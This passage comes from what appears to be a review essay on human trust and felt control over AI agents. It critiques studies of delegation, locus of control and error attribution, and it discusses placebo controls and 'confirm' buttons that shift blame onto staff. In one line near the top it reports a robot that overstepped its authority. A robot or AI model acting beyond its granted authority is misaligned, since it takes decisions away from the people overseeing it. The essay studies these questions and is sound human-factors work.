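Evidence on whether control raises trust is mixed. People gave slightly higher moral trust ratings to the firefighting robot that left them more decisions. But in *Plan-Then-Execute*, letting people edit and correct an agent's work did not significantly change their trust. Kroon's stop button also did not help restore trust after a robot overstepped its authority.

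Trust ratings are also hard to interpret when someone has a veto. Suppose a doctor can undo any placement for ten minutes and says she trusts the agent. She may only mean that she is happy to use it while she can correct it. If she refused to work with the agent once the hospital removed the undo button, that would mean the button had made her feel safe without making her willing to be vulnerable.

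Trust in an agent may raise felt control. Two of the health professionals in the TNO interviews stopped watching the agent's patients because they were confident it would decide well, and they felt none of the pressure the others described. But people who trust an agent may also use their control less. *Supporting Cognition With Modern Technology*, a review, describes a study by Li and colleagues of automated driving and openness, a personality trait that includes curiosity and seeking new experiences. People who scored higher on openness trusted the automation less. In a simulator, they also monitored it more and took over more often and earlier. So the drivers who trusted the car less exercised more control over it, whether or not they felt more in control. The review also mentions another study with conflicting results.

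A third factor, such as the agent's accuracy, could produce the whole correlation between trust and felt control. Suppose 50 doctors work with an agent that is right 95% of the time, and they give average ratings of 6 out of 7 for both trust and sense of control. Another 50 work with an agent that is right 70% of the time, and their average ratings are both 3. Trust and felt control will be strongly correlated across all 100 doctors, even if the more trusting doctors within each group don't feel any more in control than their colleagues.

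*Investigating the sense of agency and its relation to subclinical traits* corrects its analysis of how much control people felt for how well they thought they had performed, because such judgements may affect the sense of agency. Studies of trust and felt control need the same correction.

The third factor may be something other than reliability. Jacovi and colleagues point out that a developer with a large budget can afford both a good model and an attractive interface. People may then trust the model because of the interface, and would trust it just as much if the model got worse. They cite a case in which an interface increased doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly increasing their accuracy. Smooth buttons and quick animations might make people feel in control for equally poor reasons.

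### Locus of control

People also come to the task with different beliefs about how much they influence what happens to them. Psychologists call this locus of control, a concept that *From Locus of Control to Fear* traces to the psychologist Julian Rotter. People with an internal locus of control believe that outcomes depend on their own actions, while people with an external one attribute outcomes to chance or to others.

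The TNO researchers write that locus of control affects people's trust in machines and how much control they think they have in specific situations. They cite *The effects of personality and locus of control on trust in humans* (Sharan and Romano, 2020), in which 171 people played an online card game. Players saw four cards and guessed whether a hidden fifth was higher or lower than the fourth. In each of ten rounds, about a third of them got a suggestion supposedly from an AI, a third got one supposedly from earlier players, and the rest got none. The suggestions were actually random, and so was the feedback on whether a guess was right.

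Players with a more internal locus of control followed suggestions less often, but the link was weak (p = 0.083) and explained about 3% of the differences between players. After accounting for other personality traits, Sharan and Romano found that these players also gave lower trust ratings (p = 0.016), although the overall model was not significant.

The figures for following suggestions are not very informative, because they would look much the same if hardly anyone had followed the suggestions. When a random suggestion points to one of two answers, a player who ignores it will still match it in five rounds out of ten on average. Players with the supposed AI matched 5.02 suggestions, and players with supposed human advice matched 4.58. Individual scores also varied no more than they would by chance (a standard deviation of 1.36, compared with 1.58 for ten coin flips).

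The game also had no consequences beyond entertainment. Jacovi and colleagues argue that asking people whether they trust an AI with a trivial task doesn't measure trust, because they risk nothing by relying on it. More importantly for the TNO claim, Sharan and Romano never asked players how much control they felt over the AI. Their study gives weak support to the claim about trust and none to the claim about felt control. (The other source that the TNO authors cite for their account of felt control, a 2017 article by Schaefer and colleagues on communicating an agent's intent, supports a point about trust and not about control.)

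Locus of control could still affect felt control. A doctor with an internal locus might notice every placement she didn't choose and feel that the choice was taken from her, or she might assume she is in charge and overlook how much the agent decides. Researchers would have to measure doctors' locus of control before the task and their felt control during it to find out which happens.

### When people decide and when they delegate

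People's choices about control depend on more than trust. Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration*, asked eight members of a chess club to play a game with an AI teammate of intermediate strength. On every turn, a player could either choose which type of piece to move and let the AI pick the move, or let the AI choose the type and pick the move themselves. Players could not make both decisions themselves or leave both to the AI.

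Players switched arrangement 133 times in the 381 turns analysed, and tended to do so in more critical positions (p = 0.04). In interviews, they said they often let the AI choose the piece when they had too many options or didn't know what to do. They chose it themselves when they wanted to protect a valuable piece or avoid a blunder. Some also kept this choice for themselves after the AI had made decisions they disliked.

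A player might hand over a choice because she trusts the AI, because she is tired, or because little depends on it. Delegation is therefore a poor measure of trust, just as acceptance rates are a poor measure of felt control. Preferences stated in advance may also be a poor guide, since only three of the eight players took the role they had said they would prefer.

The option to switch also meant that players had to think about who should decide as well as about the position on the board. The moves they made after switching were slightly worse, losing an average of 43 hundredths of a pawn, compared with 33 when they didn't switch (p = 0.008). Switching may have distracted them, or they may have switched in positions that were harder to play. The statistical tests also treated the 381 choices as independent, although they came from only eight people, so the p-values overstate the strength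 of the evidence.

Trust depended partly on whether players won. The five who won rated their trust in the AI at 3.53 out of 6 on average, compared with 1.77 for the three who drew, although everyone had the same AI. With so few players, the difference could be chance, but it fits Kox's mission, where people trusted the same robot less if it had led them into quicksand.

### Correcting the wrong decision

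To control a team, a person also has to know which of their decisions caused the result. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with a naval battle game. Every minute, each of the 26 players decided how many of their five aircraft would attack the enemy's carrier and how many would defend their own. One AI advised on attack and another on defence. Players waited up to seven minutes to see their final score, so they had to work out for themselves which decisions had helped.

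In these games, the timing of the defence mattered most. Players did best when they sent defending aircraft late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending them early and together. The timing of the attack mattered less, yet after a bad game, players often kept their defensive strategy and attacked later in the next game.

Parakh and Feigh take this as a sign that players blamed the wrong adviser, but the experiment gives clearer evidence of how players changed their play than of whom they blamed. Parakh and Feigh also suggest that players may have attacked later to keep more aircraft in reserve for defence, which wouldn't require blaming the attack adviser. They identified the best strategy from the games people played, not from a proof, and players who departed from the advice then received different advice than other players did.

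A player who changes the timing of the attack after a loss may well feel that she is taking charge. She does control the timing, but changing it can't do much to improve the result she cares about. A monitoring screen wouldn't solve this unless it also helped her see which decision had mattered.

At the end, the researchers asked players whether they had felt a need to control which targets the aircraft engaged, and then asked, "Did this lack of control affect your reliance on AIs?" The published analysis covers only players' decisions and scores, not their answers to these questions. A "yes" would be ambiguous, because a player who can't choose targets might rely on the AIs more, having no alternative, or less, out of frustration.

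### When felt control misleads

People can overestimate or underestimate how much they control. According to *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency*, they partly infer whether they caused something, for example because the effect came right after their action.

This makes it easy to create a placebo control, one that does nothing although its user believes it works. Suppose a nurse supervises an agent that marks 30% of messages to a health line as urgent. Her screen has a slider labelled "caution" that isn't connected to anything. She moves it up and watches the next five messages. The chance that the agent marks at least one of them as urgent is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, so she will probably see what looks like an effect. To discover that the slider does nothing, she would have to compare many messages at each setting. If she checked 200 at each, she would find that the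 agent marked about 60 as urgent both times.

People can also have control without feeling it. In *Illusory agency attribution to others performing actions similar to one's own*, some participants reported that a cursor seemed to move automatically, even though they knew they were controlling it. Someone working alongside an agent whose actions are similar to her own might have the same experience and stop using the control she has.

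Researchers can measure such errors by varying people's actual control and asking each time how much control they felt. *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula* describes one such task, in which a person had ten seconds to move a blue box onto a green one with a mouse. Without the person's knowledge, the mouse controlled the box for anything from none to all of that time. After each of 50 trials, the person rated their control from 0 to 100.

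A similar test in the emergency unit could vary how many of a doctor's reversals take effect. With invented ratings, two doctors might answer like this:

| Reversals that take effect | First doctor's felt control | Second doctor's felt control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 10 |
| Half | 72 | 45 |
| All | 75 | 80 |

The first doctor feels more in control on average (72 compared with 45), but her ratings hardly depend on whether her reversals work. The second doctor would feel less in control when her reversals failed, so she could tell that she had lost control. If a study reported only average felt control, the design that produced the first doctor's answers would look better.

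Jacovi and colleagues propose much the same test for trust, which is to measure it, change how trustworthy the AI is, and measure it again. If trust doesn't change, it was unwarranted, even if the AI was trustworthy. By analogy, a doctor's feeling of control is unwarranted if she would feel the same with a button that did nothing, even when her button works.

If the doctor used the button successfully yesterday, her feeling of control depends partly on the button's actual condition. She couldn't notice immediately if it failed this morning, but she would have found out if it had been broken for weeks. If she has never used it, her feeling is based on a picture of a button. How often she needs to test it depends on how often such buttons fail and how much harm a patient could suffer before she noticed a failure.

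### Whether to design for the feeling

Designers have good reason to care about felt control, because people who feel in control may pay closer attention and accept more responsibility for the result. Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, add that people who face too many options and too much information may tire of deciding, leave the work to a machine and stop feeling responsible for it. A design that keeps people engaged could prevent this. Sharan and Romano suggest letting users customise some of an algorithm's output so that they feel less vulnerable and more in control, though they didn't test the idea.

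One could even defend a placebo control if the person has no useful decision to make. A nervous passenger in a driverless shuttle that always drives gently might relax if she could press a button marked "drive gently". She gets the ride she wants, and the button does no obvious harm.

The button could do harm if she relied on it in an emergency. If she saw smoke, she might press "drive gently" several times before looking for the emergency phone, which she would have looked for at once without the button. Similarly, a doctor who presses a dead button to reverse a patient's placement might believe she has dealt with the problem, and so not call a colleague or run after the patient. False assurance can therefore reduce actual control by keeping people from using the other means they have.

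Feeling in control without having control can also get people blamed for things they could not change. Suppose the agent makes the doctor click "confirm" for every placement, gives her two seconds to do it and goes ahead whether she clicks or not. Clicking may make her feel involved, and the hospital gets a record with her name next to every decision. If a patient dies, it will look from the record as if she approved the placement, although she had neither the time to judge it nor the power to stop it. The hospital may benefit from this, which is a reason to be suspicious when an organisation, rather than its staff, wants the staff to feel more in control.

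Chiou and Lee argue that complete control is unattainable in open settings, where nobody can foresee every situation. They propose designing machines for responsivity, the ability to anticipate what is needed and respond usefully. Their preliminary criteria include timely communication of the machine's limitations and adjustment to the person's needs and preferences. They also want the machine to put shared goals, such as a commander's, before the goals of the person working with it when the two conflict. If the hospital wants the last bed for one patient and the doctor wants it for another, a responsive agent might follow the hospital's choice. That could preserve the hospital's control but reduce the doctor's, and she would be right to feel less in control.

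Designers can support the feeling of control by making real control easier to notice. When the doctor reverses a placement, the screen could show where the patient is now and warn her at once if the reversal failed. She could test the button at the start of each shift. The hospital could also record how long she had for each decision and whether she could still have changed it, so that anyone who later asks why she let a placement stand can see whether she had a choice.
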